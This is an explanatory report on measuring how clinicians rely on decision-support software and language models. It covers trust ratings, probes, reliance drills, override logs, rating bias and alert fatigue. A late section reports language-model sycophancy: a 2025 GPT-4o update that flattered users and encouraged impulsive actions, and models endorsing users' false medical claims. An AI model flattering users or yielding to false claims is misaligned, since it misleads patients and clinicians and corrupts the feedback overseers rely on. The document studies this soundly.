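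The calculation treats the two answers as independent evidence of reliance, but a gap in knowledge can cause both errors. A doctor who has never seen a rash may accept wrong advice about it twice and still readily reject wrong advice about other conditions. Probes should therefore cover different conditions, and it helps to record the doctor's own answer before she sees the advice.

Probes with wrong advice also cannot detect under-reliance, because a clinician who ignores the software entirely will pass every one. To identify her, a hospital would also need cases in which she is wrong at first and the software is right.

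### Asking doctors after every case

A simpler approach is to keep asking clinicians how much they trust the system. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) did this with 20 doctors recruited online. Each doctor diagnosed 30 simulated patients, choosing from four conditions. For each patient, the doctor gave an initial diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and stated confidence, and made a final choice. The doctor then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Without help, the doctors diagnosed about 74% of cases correctly, while the simulated AI was correct in about 71%.

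A doctor's latest trust rating was related to her errors on the next case. When trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These figures cover only cases where the doctor and the AI initially disagreed.

These doctors gave each trust rating before the decision it was meant to predict, so the rating could not be a reaction to that decision. The dermatologists, by contrast, rated their trust once, at the end. Asking for a rating also seems to change behaviour little. In a separate test, laypeople answering science questions switched to the AI's answer in 49% of disagreements when they were asked to rate their trust and in 50% when they were not.

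But Srinivasan and Thomason pooled the doctors' decisions instead of comparing each doctor with herself. The gap between 26% and 8% could mean that the same doctor follows more mistaken advice when her trust is high, or that some doctors always give high trust ratings and follow more mistaken advice than their colleagues. In the first case, a hospital would need to know the doctor's current level of trust. In the second, it could learn her tendency once and use it for some time.

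Thirty cases per doctor are too few to separate these explanations. Given their accuracy, a typical doctor and the AI would disagree on about 13 of the 30, which must then be divided by trust level and by whether the AI was right. In their later experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason calculated rates only for participants with at least three relevant cases, which left fewer than ten people in most of the groups they wanted to compare for moments of high or low trust.

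Pooling also makes the relationship between trust and reliance look stronger than it is for any one person. Across the tasks, the correlation between trust and switch rate ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations use the average switch rate at each trust level, which removes most of the chance variation in individual decisions. They are therefore not comparable with the correlation of 0.24 among the dermatologists, which compared individual people.

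Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust without asking, since a working system would not usually get a rating after every case. They tested five methods:

- the AI's accuracy over the last five cases
- the difference between the AI's accuracy and the user's own accuracy so far
- a running score that rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong
- the same score, with more weight on cases where the AI was confident
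- a regression model that estimated how trust changed after each case

They trained the model on 45 sessions and tested all five methods on 30 others. Correlations between the estimates and reported trust ranged from 0.25 to 0.51, and none of the methods could reliably detect moments of high or low trust. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of such moments found with the share of detections that were correct, were at most 0.5. A method that found half of the high-trust moments, and was right in half of its detections, would score 0.5.

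The first four methods ignore whether the user took the advice, so this failure does not show that behaviour is a poor guide to trust. Two doctors who saw the same sequence of right and wrong diagnoses would get the same running score, even if one accepted all of them and the other none. A better test would include which diagnoses each person accepted and how long they took to accept them.

All five methods were tested in settings where participants learned the correct answer immediately, which seldom happens in a clinic. Without that feedback, a doctor may judge the software by how often it agrees with her. Raees and Papangelis note that people can trust a system highly because it matches their own views, without having properly assessed its advice.

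A hospital might instead ask a language model to infer a clinician's trust from her messages. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) argues that anyone who replaces questionnaires with such inferences must check whether the same input gives the same result. If the model rates her trust as high the first time it processes a conversation and low the second, the hospital can't rely on the rating. A consistent rating could still be wrong, so the hospital would also need to compare it with her behaviour.

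### Allowing for luck

Even with perfect records, a few decisions can give a very misleading impression of someone. Suppose 100 doctors each have a 30% chance of accepting a piece of wrong advice, and each receives three wrong suggestions in a month. By chance, about 22 of them will accept two or three, with an average acceptance rate of 71%. Their manager sends these 22 on a training course. Even if the course has no effect, they will accept about 30% the next month, like everyone else, and the course will seem to have more than halved their over-reliance.

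People with extreme scores have usually had some luck, good or bad, that is unlikely to repeat, so their next scores tend to be closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The effect is weaker, but still present, when people really differ.

The chest X-ray study of 140 radiologists, in which the same program helped some and harmed others, nearly produced a false finding when the researchers used the same cases to measure each radiologist's unaided error and her benefit from the program. The weakest radiologists seemed to benefit most, with about 0.3 points of extra benefit for each extra point of unaided error. But a radiologist who happens to do badly on a case without help will probably do better on it with help, even if the help is worthless.

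The researchers avoided this problem by split sampling, which uses separate cases for the two measurements so that bad luck in the first set cannot look like improvement in the second. The relationship was then no longer statistically significant. A hospital could likewise use odd-numbered cases to identify over-reliers and even-numbered cases to measure how much they over-rely. Swaroop and colleagues could have done something similar by excluding the probes from the total they were predicting.

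Split sampling prevents a false pattern, but it leaves fewer cases for judging each person. Shrinkage makes better use of a short record by moving each person's rate towards the group's average. The shorter the record, the further the rate moves:

estimated rate = w × clinician's own rate + (1 − w) × group average

w = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of wrong suggestions she has faced, and k depends on how much clinicians differ. A common choice is k = m(1 − m) ÷ v − 1, where m is the group's average rate and v is the variance of clinicians' true rates. If the average is 30% and the true rates have a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, then v is about 0.03 and k is 0.21 ÷ 0.03 − 1, or 6.

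| Doctor | Wrong suggestions accepted | Own rate | Weight on own rate (w) | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 of 2 | 100% | 25% | 48% |
| D | 14 of 20 | 70% | 77% | 61% |
| E | 0 of 2 | 0% | 25% | 23% |

Doctor C has the highest raw rate of accepting wrong suggestions, but Doctor D is more likely to be a heavy over-relier because her record is ten times as long. Doctor E has accepted none so far, but the best guess is that she would accept nearly a quarter of them in the long run.

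To find k, the hospital has to estimate how much of the variation between its clinicians is not due to chance, which requires records from many of them. If the clinicians hardly differ, k will be large and everyone's estimate will stay near the average. The estimate also depends on which group's average is used. If trainees have a higher average rate than consultants, shrinking a trainee's rate towards the trainee average would make her look less careful than a consultant with an identical record. That may be the better prediction, but she could reasonably object to a label based mostly on what other trainees did.

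The formula also shows how long an estimate can take. The average dermatologist faced only 2.6 wrong suggestions that could count against her, so with k at 6 her own record would get 30% of the weight. Raising this to 80% would take 24 wrong suggestions. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, a clinician would see that many in about 480 cases, and by then her habits may have changed. The hospital would also have to find out which suggestions were wrong.

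### Whether to use probes in live care

Deliberate errors by the software would shorten the wait, but a doctor may act on the wrong advice before anyone can stop her, which could hurt a real patient. Swaroop and colleagues concede that doctors will know if the patient is invented, and the test then no longer shows how they normally behave.

Regular probes could also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases and the hospital inserts wrong advice in another 5%. Doctors would then see twice as many errors, and a sensible doctor would trust the software less, even when it is right.

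Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose managing some of these risks with reliance drills, in which an organisation secretly impairs an AI system's output to see whether users follow advice on problems they would have solved better alone. A student who follows the impaired advice has not over-relied in this sense if she could not have made the diagnosis herself. The drills resemble the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. Hunter and colleagues describe how to run such drills but do not report a trial of one.

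The organisation first decides what kind of mistake to introduce, which must be subtle enough to be a fair test but serious enough that missing it matters. Someone can edit the output by hand or instruct a language model to mislead the user. In one example, GPT-4o mini, instructed this way, attributed a heart sound to aortic stenosis (a narrowed valve) when the correct answer was a hole between the heart's upper chambers.

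The organisation then has to choose between an unannounced drill during normal work, which shows most accurately what people do, and one in a separate test setting, which is safer. For hospitals, Hunter and colleagues suggest that a manager could secretly time drills to avoid emergencies, or that some doctors could be allowed to suspend them. Afterwards, the organisation checks for harm and explains the drill to those who took part. Without this explanation, staff may start rejecting good advice or turn to AI tools that nobody monitors. Even with it, they may become anxious about being tricked again.

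These precautions are not enough to justify wrong advice about real patients. A manager cannot reliably predict when a routine case will become an emergency, and the patient has not agreed to take part. The only plausible exception is work the hospital can hold back and check. Hunter and colleagues imagine doctors using an AI assistant to draft emails to patients. In a drill, a hospital could stop every email before it was sent, though it would still have to make sure the patient got a correct answer in time.

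Testing clinicians on past cases is safer. A radiology department could mix old images, with known diagnoses and deliberately wrong suggestions, into a radiologist's usual list. She would agree to this in advance but not know which images were tests, and the department would keep her reports on them out of patients' records. Swaroop and colleagues mention that airport baggage screening already mixes test items into normal work, though to keep staff alert. The tests would take time away from real cases, and they would be harder to disguise in a clinic where the doctor meets the patient.

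Elsewhere, simulated cases are the best substitute. They can include both correct and wrong advice, so they can detect both under-reliance and over-reliance. But doctors who know they are in a simulation may check everything more carefully than usual. The simulation should at least reproduce the ward's time pressure and interruptions. In the first alien experiment, over-reliance in an opening shift without timers did not predict how people behaved once they had worked under time pressure.

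A drill also needs a better scoring rule than pass or fail. In one of Hunter and colleagues' examples, a medical student who leaves even one mistake unreported fails and is flagged as potentially over-reliant. A careful student who misses 10% of mistakes would fail a drill containing ten mistakes 65% of the time. It would be fairer to estimate each student's miss rate, shrink it towards the group's average and report how uncertain the estimate is.

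## What acceptances, overrides and ratings say about the advice

Hospitals that use decision support usually log acceptances and overrides, and often ratings too. A clinician who accepts almost everything also accepts most of the mistakes, so her acceptances are weak evidence that the advice was good unless you know how she usually responds. The easiest way to judge the software from the log, counting acceptances as successes and overrides as failures, doesn't account for this.

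### One click from three clinicians

Suppose a system's advice is right 80% of the time, and three clinicians each receive 1,000 pieces of it. The trusting clinician accepts 95% of the right advice and 85% of the wrong advice. The discerning clinician accepts 90% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, and the distrusting clinician accepts 30% and 10%.

The trusting clinician accepts 760 of the 800 pieces of advice that are right and 170 of the 200 that are wrong. Of the 930 pieces she accepts, 760 are right, or 82%. The other figures in the table come from the same calculation.

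| Clinician | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Chance the advice was right, after an acceptance | Chance the advice was right, after an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 760 of 800 | 170 of 200 | 760/930 = 82% | 40/70 = 57% |
| Discerning | 720 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 720/780 = 92% | 80/220 = 36% |
| Distrusting | 240 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 240/260 = 92% | 560/740 = 76% |

Before a clinician responds, a piece of advice has an 80% chance of being right. If the trusting clinician accepts it, that chance barely rises, but if she overrides it, the chance falls to 57%. When the distrusting clinician accepts advice, that is strong evidence that it is right. Her override is only weak evidence against the advice, which is still probably right.

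An acceptance from the distrusting clinician is as strong evidence that the advice was right as one from the discerning clinician, even though she accepts much less advice. This is because both are three times as likely to accept right advice as wrong advice (90% against 30% for the discerning clinician, and 30% against 10% for the distrusting one). The trusting clinician is only 1.1 times as likely, so an acceptance from that clinician is much weaker evidence. Similarly, the strength of an override as evidence that the advice was wrong depends on how much more often the clinician overrides wrong advice than right advice. The discerning clinician is seven times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice, the trusting clinician three times, and the distrusting clinician only 1.3 times.

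### How a trusting hospital can miss a decline

Now suppose the system's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, perhaps after a faulty update, and the clinicians' habits stay the same.

| Clinician | Acceptance rate at 80% accuracy | Acceptance rate at 60% accuracy | Decisions needed before and after to detect the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 93% | 91% | about 2,900 each |
| Discerning | 78% | 66% | about 220 each |
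| Distrusting | 26% | 22% | about 1,800 each |

(The last column assumes a conventional significance test with an 80% chance of detecting the change.)

The acceptance rate falls by the loss of accuracy multiplied by the gap between a clinician's rates of accepting right and wrong advice. For the trusting clinician, that is 20 points × 0.10, or 2 points, while the number of wrong pieces of advice she accepts doubles from 170 to 340 in every 1,000 pieces she receives. The same would be true across a hospital full of clinicians like her.

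Comparing acceptance rates between hospitals can mislead in the same way. Trusting clinicians accept 91% of the advice from a system that is right 60% of the time, while discerning clinicians accept 78% of the advice from one that is right 80% of the time. A buyer who relied on acceptance rates would choose the less accurate system.

If the hospital knows its clinicians' rates, it can work backwards to the system's accuracy:

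accuracy = (acceptance rate − rate for wrong advice) ÷ (rate for right advice − rate for wrong advice)

For the discerning clinician after the decline, the formula gives (66 − 30) ÷ 60, or 60%, which is correct. It is much less useful for the trusting clinician, because she accepts right and wrong advice at similar rates, and dividing by the small gap between them magnifies any error. If the hospital thought she accepted 97% of right advice when she actually accepted 95%, it would estimate the system's accuracy at 50% instead of 60%. The same two-point error for the discerning clinician would give 58%.

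### Overrides under chart review

Researchers can judge whether real overrides were appropriate by reading the patients' records. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, did this for warnings about prescriptions for patients with poor kidney function. They compared the 25 most frequent overriders, who overrode 95% of their warnings, with colleagues who overrode 79%. Reviewers judged 28% of the frequent overriders' overrides appropriate and 32% of their colleagues'.

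In terms of the three-clinician example, the advice was right in roughly 70% of overrides by both frequent and infrequent overriders, so there was little reason to take one group's overrides more seriously. But the study covered only 289 overrides, so it could have missed a ten-point gap between the groups. The pattern also varied by drug. When they overrode advice about metformin, a diabetes drug, infrequent overriders were right more often (54% against 21%). For hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic, frequent overriders were right more often (41% against 25%), but that difference could easily be chance.

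The type of alert seems to matter more than the type of person. In earlier work on drug interactions, Cho's team judged 63% of overrides appropriate, about twice the share for kidney warnings.

Logged acceptances can be even less reliable than overrides. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewed 382 medication alerts from an emergency department in Seoul, all of kinds that doctors often overrode. Only 7.0% of the alerts logged as overridden and 7.7% of those logged as accepted suited the patient's condition, so the logged response was almost no guide to whether an alert was appropriate.

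The reason is that in most of these acceptances, the doctor cancelled the order when the alert appeared but entered it again within 48 hours. The study's totals imply that this happened in about 155 of the 182 logged acceptances. A log that records only the first click would count these cases as successes.

Chart review is an imperfect standard too. Park and colleagues' reviewers often disagreed, especially about whether the doctor had responded appropriately. Their agreement on that question was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Cho and colleagues reached 0.93 after refining their criteria on 50 practice cases.

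Many overrides do not express disagreement. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes 742 overrides of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. In 650 of them, users said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. They may have agreed with the advice but not been ready to act on it, so a hospital that counted these overrides as software errors would be wrong about most of them.

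### Who leaves a rating

Ratings seem to express a clinician's opinion more directly than acceptances or overrides do, but few clinicians leave them. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) reports that users rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%) with a language model built into the health records of an American academic medical centre. Residents (doctors in specialist training) used the model often but seldom rated it, while nurses rated it far more. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a Belgian hospital's pilot in which 28 senior physicians rated 5.8% of answers. Feedback dwindled once the whole hospital had the tool.

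People who do rate answers have different standards. In the American centre's cardiology department, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. Together they rejected 20%. If the physicians had given 40 of the ratings and the nurse practitioners 10, and each group had rejected answers at the same rate, the combined figure would have been about 73% for the same model. The physicians complained of false statements and missing details, whereas a brief summary may have been enough for the nurse practitioners. But the two groups also asked different questions, and one or two dissatisfied physicians could account for all nine rejections.

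People may also be more inclined to rate bad answers than good ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are bad, and users rate one in ten of the bad answers but only one in a hundred of the good ones, users will leave 10 negative ratings and 9 positive ones. More than half the ratings will be negative, although 90% of the answers were good.

Trends in ratings are ambiguous for the same reason. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) reports that the share of feedback describing errors fell from 78.6% in September to 30.0% in December, and credits the developers' repairs. In support of this, complaints about one fault dropped after the developers worked on it. But the share would also have fallen if users had tired of reporting errors, or if the most dissatisfied had stopped using the software. Checking a random sample of answers each month would distinguish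 between these explanations.

Even a single rating can be hard to interpret. In the Belgian pilot, one physician gave an answer a thumbs-up but commented that it had misreported an eye operation. Another called an answer's conclusion correct but gave it a thumbs-down because some details of a bleeding-risk score were wrong.

### Estimating the clinicians and the advice together

When several clinicians respond to the same piece of advice, the hospital can combine their responses. Suppose the discerning clinician accepts a suggestion, and the trusting and distrusting clinicians override it. Before anyone responded, the odds that the suggestion was right were 4 to 1. The discerning clinician's acceptance multiplies those odds by 3, the trusting clinician's override divides them by 3, and the distrusting clinician's override divides them by about 1.3. The result is roughly 3 to 1, or a 76% chance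 that the suggestion was right, although a majority vote would count it as wrong.

This calculation needs each clinician's two rates, and estimating those normally takes many cases with known answers. The statisticians Dawid and Skene found a way round the problem in 1979. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to infer patients' true responses from the answers on record. Their method estimates the raters' reliability and the truth at the same time. Applied to decision support, it would work like this:

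1. Guess how likely each piece of advice is to be right, for example from the share of clinicians who accepted it.
2. Use these guesses to calculate how often each clinician accepts right advice and how often she accepts wrong advice.
3. Use those rates, with Bayes' rule, to revise the probability that each piece of advice is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Step 2 counts each piece of advice as partly right and partly wrong, according to its probability of being right. For example, a clinician accepts two pieces with probabilities of 90% and 40%, and overrides one with a probability of 60%. The expected number of right pieces is 1.9, of which she accepted 1.3, or 68%. The expected number of wrong pieces is 1.1, of which she accepted 0.7, or 64%. On this evidence, she hardly distinguishes right advice from wrong advice.

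The method needs at least three clinicians to respond to the same advice. With only one, a 78% acceptance rate could come from the discerning clinician in the example or from someone who clicks at random. With two, there are three independent figures (how often both accept, only the first does, or only the second does) but five unknowns, which are the system's accuracy and two rates for each clinician. With three, there are seven figures and seven unknowns, which is just enough. Usually only one person on a ward answers an alert, so the hospital would have to ask others to review the same cases.

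The estimation also needs either some cases with known answers or an assumption that most raters are better than chance. Otherwise, the pattern of clicks would look the same if all the right advice were wrong and all the wrong advice right, with each clinician's acceptance rates for right and wrong advice swapped. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes an example outside medicine, in which two language models sorted programmers' comments and the estimation started from 400 cases labelled by people.

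*TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) proposes variants of the method that are less prone to error when a clinician's record is short. Shrinkage serves the same purpose.

The most doubtful assumption is that clinicians make their mistakes independently of one another. Some wrong advice is plausible enough to fool nearly all of them. Suppose clinicians accept 90% of right advice, 10% of obviously wrong advice and 90% of plausible wrong advice, and that the two kinds of wrong advice are equally common. The method uses only the average acceptance rate for wrong advice, which is 50%. If three clinicians all accept a suggestion from a system that is right 80% of the time, the method gives a 4% chance that the suggestion is wrong, but the true chance is 11%.

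Item response models, which come from educational testing, can help because they allow some cases to be harder than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out one of them, called GLAD:

chance that a rater is correct = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−ability × ease of the case))

A rater with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of being correct when the ease is 1, and a 55% chance when it is 0.1. However, GLAD gives each rater a single ability, which cannot describe the trusting clinician, who responds correctly to 95% of right advice and 15% of wrong advice. A hospital would want a model with two rates for each clinician and a difficulty for each case, which would need still more data to fit.

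### When the sceptic is right

Any scheme that gives some clinicians' overrides less weight may suppress a warning from the only person who has noticed a fault. The danger is greatest when the hospital measures reliability by agreement with colleagues. Suppose two trusting clinicians and a discerning one respond to the same 1,000 pieces of advice, 200 of which are wrong. The majority will accept about 160 of the wrong pieces. If the hospital treats the majority's view as the truth, it will conclude that the discerning clinician overrode 173 pieces of correct advice, although 101 of those pieces were wrong. Dawid and Skene's method can correct this over repeated rounds if the clinicians' errors are independent, but not if the two trusting clinicians tend to miss the same errors.

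Even a clinician who really does override too much is a valuable source of information about the system's mistakes. In the three-clinician example, the distrusting clinician overrides 180 of the 200 wrong pieces of advice, compared with 140 for the discerning clinician and 30 for the trusting one. Her overrides catch the most mistakes, but they also include 560 rejections of good advice. About one in four of her overrides would lead a reviewer to a real mistake, which makes them well worth reviewing when the drug can kill.

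The hospital can therefore give her overrides little weight when it estimates the system's overall accuracy, and still investigate them. Her reasons will often show whether an override was right, whatever her record. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant for staff admitting patients to hospital that also appeared when outpatient clinicians opened a patient's record. Those outpatient clinicians were right to override it, even if they override every alert.

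Reading large numbers of override reasons used to be impractical. In *Why do users override alerts?*, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center used a language model to summarise 3,919 comments that clinicians had left on eight alerts. A summary could leave out one pharmacist's report of a dangerous dose in favour of a more common complaint about wording, so someone should still read the comments about serious harm individually.

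Cho and colleagues' results also support the sceptics to some extent. The clinicians who overrode advice most often were almost as likely as their colleagues to have a good reason for doing so. And a high override rate may reflect a clinician's patients or ward more than her attitude.

### Retraining on decisions the software has influenced

Developers may use clinicians' decisions to train the next version of the software as well as to judge the current one. If they treat the trusting clinician's decisions as the correct answers, the software will seem 93% accurate instead of 80%, because she confirms 85% of its mistakes. Training on her decisions would teach the software to repeat those mistakes. If the developers instead train the software to stop giving the advice that the distrusting clinician overrides, 76% of the advice it unlearns will be good.

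The new version then influences the next set of decisions. Suppose a program wrongly classes a certain kind of faint shadow as harmless. Radiologists who trust it report these shadows as harmless, and their reports are used to train the next version, which classes them as harmless with more confidence. The radiologists then become less likely to object, so the acceptance rate rises even if nobody is careless.

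Software can also cut off the feedback needed to correct it. Unell and colleagues trained a model to predict, before the language model answered, whether the user would reject the answer, and they retrained it every week on the latest ratings. Given one rejected and one accepted answer, it ranked the rejected one as riskier 72% of the time. A version that used only the question did so 62% of the time, so adding the user's profession and department and the choice of language model improved the predictions.

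They suggest that a hospital could use such predictions to withhold answers the user would probably reject. At a strict setting, their model would have withheld 25 of 427 answers, 22 of which users had rejected. But if a hospital withheld answers from cardiologists because they had disliked earlier ones, it would receive fewer ratings from them, and the software might keep withholding answers long after someone had fixed the fault. The hospital could avoid this by showing a random sample of the answers it would otherwise withhold.

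A similar precaution would weaken the radiologists' loop. For a random sample of scans, they could record their own reading before seeing the program's, and developers could train the program on those readings or on later test results. Strong and colleagues add that hospitals should monitor shifts in clinicians' reliance as well as in the software's performance, because a rise in acceptance could mean either that the advice has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking it.

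### How approval teaches language models to agree

Training a language model on approval can make it sycophantic, meaning that it tends to endorse what the user believes even when the user is wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

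OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made a model more sycophantic. The company trains a model by scoring its answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and the company went ahead. Users' approval therefore misled OpenAI in both training and testing. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, nobody can say how much of the problem came from the ratings.

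A small preference for agreement can become a strong habit, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the usual procedure, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score the answers they prefer more highly. Suppose that when a user is mistaken, raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects them in 60% of comparisons. In the standard model of such choices, the gap between the two rewards is the logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. Training then changes the odds that the model agrees:

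new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards. With this gap, each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. A model that agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time before training would do so 27% of the time with β at 1 and 65% with β at 5. If raters were evenly split, the rate would stay at 20%, and if 60% of them preferred the correction, it would fall to 3% with β at 5. The example is simplified because it gives every agreeing answer the same reward. In computer experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and shifted models' behaviour. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward.

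Clinicians' ratings could easily be biased towards advice that agrees with them. A doctor who wrongly suspects pneumonia will probably find an answer that supports her suspicion more convincing than one that doesn't, and she has no way of knowing that she should rate it lower.

Recent tests show that language models sometimes give way to users' false claims on medical questions. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, put false claims to five models in 1.2 million trials. The models endorsed the claim 2.5% of the time when it came with the original question. When a model had first answered correctly and the user then objected, it gave way 7.0% of the time (0.4% to 14.1% across models). Users who claimed to be physicians succeeded more often than laypeople (9.0% against 5.1%), and their odds of success were 2.6 times as high after allowing for differences between questions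 and models.

This matters in hospitals because the software often has information about who is asking. For example, Griot and colleagues' assistant automatically receives the user's name and role with every question. But Ping and colleagues' simulated physicians used their title to press a false claim, and a role mentioned in the background may have less effect.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates with simulated patients, who repeated a mistaken diagnosis over three turns without adding new symptoms. Nine models adopted the patient's diagnosis as the most likely one in 23% of conversations. When the mistaken diagnosis was close to the right one, the two best models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did so in 11% and 16% of conversations. One older model, Gemma-3-27B, accepted an invented disease half the time, whereas Claude Sonnet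 5 never did. Neither study tested why the models behaved this way, so approval-based training is a likely but unproven cause.

Sycophancy also makes conversation logs harder to interpret. If a model suggests a clot in the lung but then agrees with a doctor who insists on pneumonia, their final diagnoses match. A hospital that stored only the final answer would record an acceptance, and perhaps a thumbs-up, for advice the doctor had rejected. To record the rejection, the hospital would have to keep the model's first answer and the doctor's reply.

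## Separating the clinician's tendency from the clinical setting

Suppose a clinician overrides 90% of her alerts at hospital A and 75% at hospital B, while her colleagues override 92% of theirs at A and only 50% at B. Compared with her colleagues, she is slightly more accepting of alerts at A and much less accepting at B. Her own rates alone would make her look sceptical at both hospitals, and a little less so at B.

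Percentage points are a poor measure of these gaps because the same number of points is a bigger change near 100% than near 50%. A clinician whose override rate rises from 92% to 96% accepts half as many alerts as before, while a rise from 50% to 54% makes little difference. Statisticians therefore compare log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of overrides to acceptances.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
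|---|---|---|
| Her overrides | 90%, or 9 to 1 | 75%, or 3 to 1 |
| Her colleagues' overrides | 92%, or 11.5 to 1 | 50%, or 1 to 1 |
| Her log-odds minus theirs | 2.197 − 2.442 ≈ −0.25 | 1.099 − 0 ≈ +1.10 |

If she answered 200 alerts at each hospital, the standard error of her log-odds would be about 0.24 at A and 0.16 at B, so the gap at A could easily be luck and only the gap at B is clearly real. The gap at B is also large compared with the differences between clinicians in a real workplace. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in one New York network. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders about recommended care, and the middle half accepted between 11.8% and 28.5%, a range of 1.1 on the log-odds scale.

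### The alert and the patient

Much of the difference in override rates between hospitals comes from what their software warns about. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) examined 102,887 alerts sent to 611 physicians in a Seoul emergency department. The physicians overrode 52% of allergy alerts, 65% of dose alerts and 66% of drug-interaction alerts. They also overrode 57% of alerts about the sickest patients, 69% about the least sick, and 86% about patients who had come in with a cut. A doctor who mostly treated cuts would therefore look like a heavy overrider, even if she were no more inclined than her colleagues to dismiss alerts.

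Rates for one type of alert vary even more from place to place. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found override rates from 46% to 95% for allergy alerts and from 56% to 96% for interaction alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, and 98.5% of those about life-threatening reactions. Part of the difference from Seoul may come from how studies counted overrides, because the Seoul system showed a message beside the order, and Yoo and colleagues counted an override whenever the physician left the order unchanged.

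Comparing specialties that receive the same alert removes that problem. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers an alert about patients whose genes make them break down certain painkillers slowly.

| Specialty | Alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 75 | 4% |
| Inpatient | 462 | 14% |
| Orthopaedics | 371 | 31% |
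| Family or internal medicine | 1,008 | 52% |
| Rheumatology | 112 | 57% |

Clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings about patients who had already been given such a painkiller, and the study's totals imply that they overrode only about 4% of the rest. Many rheumatology patients have presumably taken these drugs for years without trouble, so their doctors have a reason to continue them that an emergency doctor seeing a new patient lacks. Their overrides therefore don't show that rheumatologists distrust software.

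Alerts are also right more often where the disease is more common. Suppose a program flags 80% of patients who have sepsis and 10% of those who do not. On a ward where 20% of patients have sepsis, 160 of every 240 alerts are right (67%). On a ward where 2% have it, only 16 of every 114 are right (14%). A clinician who accepts 90% of right alerts and 30% of wrong ones would override 30% of alerts on the first ward and 62% on the second, although neither she nor the program had changed.

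Some alerts are wrong regardless of the setting. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), two pharmacists checked 647 alerts, nearly all of which the software had marked as highly severe, and judged the content of 17% inappropriate. These included 28 warnings about dangerous potassium levels from products that contain very little potassium. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) describes a health system whose staff acknowledged only 13% of a sepsis model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to false alarms and workflow burden as well as to the model's failures. A rate that low across the whole workforce provides very little information about any individual staff member.

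### Alert fatigue, repeats and habit

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alerts after receiving too many, especially useless ones. Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for it using records from 2010 to 2013. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians have too much information to sort the useful alerts from the rest. The other is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert as they get used to it.

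Ancker and colleagues' results favoured overload as the explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. If a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, a similar colleague who gets five would accept about 10%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients or visits per year made no difference. However, annual totals are a crude measure of workload, and they had no data on interruptions or time pressure.

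Repeated alerts also distort an individual clinician's override record. After overriding a reminder, clinicians overrode 87.9% of its repeats for the same patient that year, and for drug alerts the figure was 99.9%. A doctor who decides once that a patient can safely take two drugs together may add an override to the log at every renewal. If the 200 alerts in the two-hospital example came from only 40 separate decisions, the standard errors would more than double.

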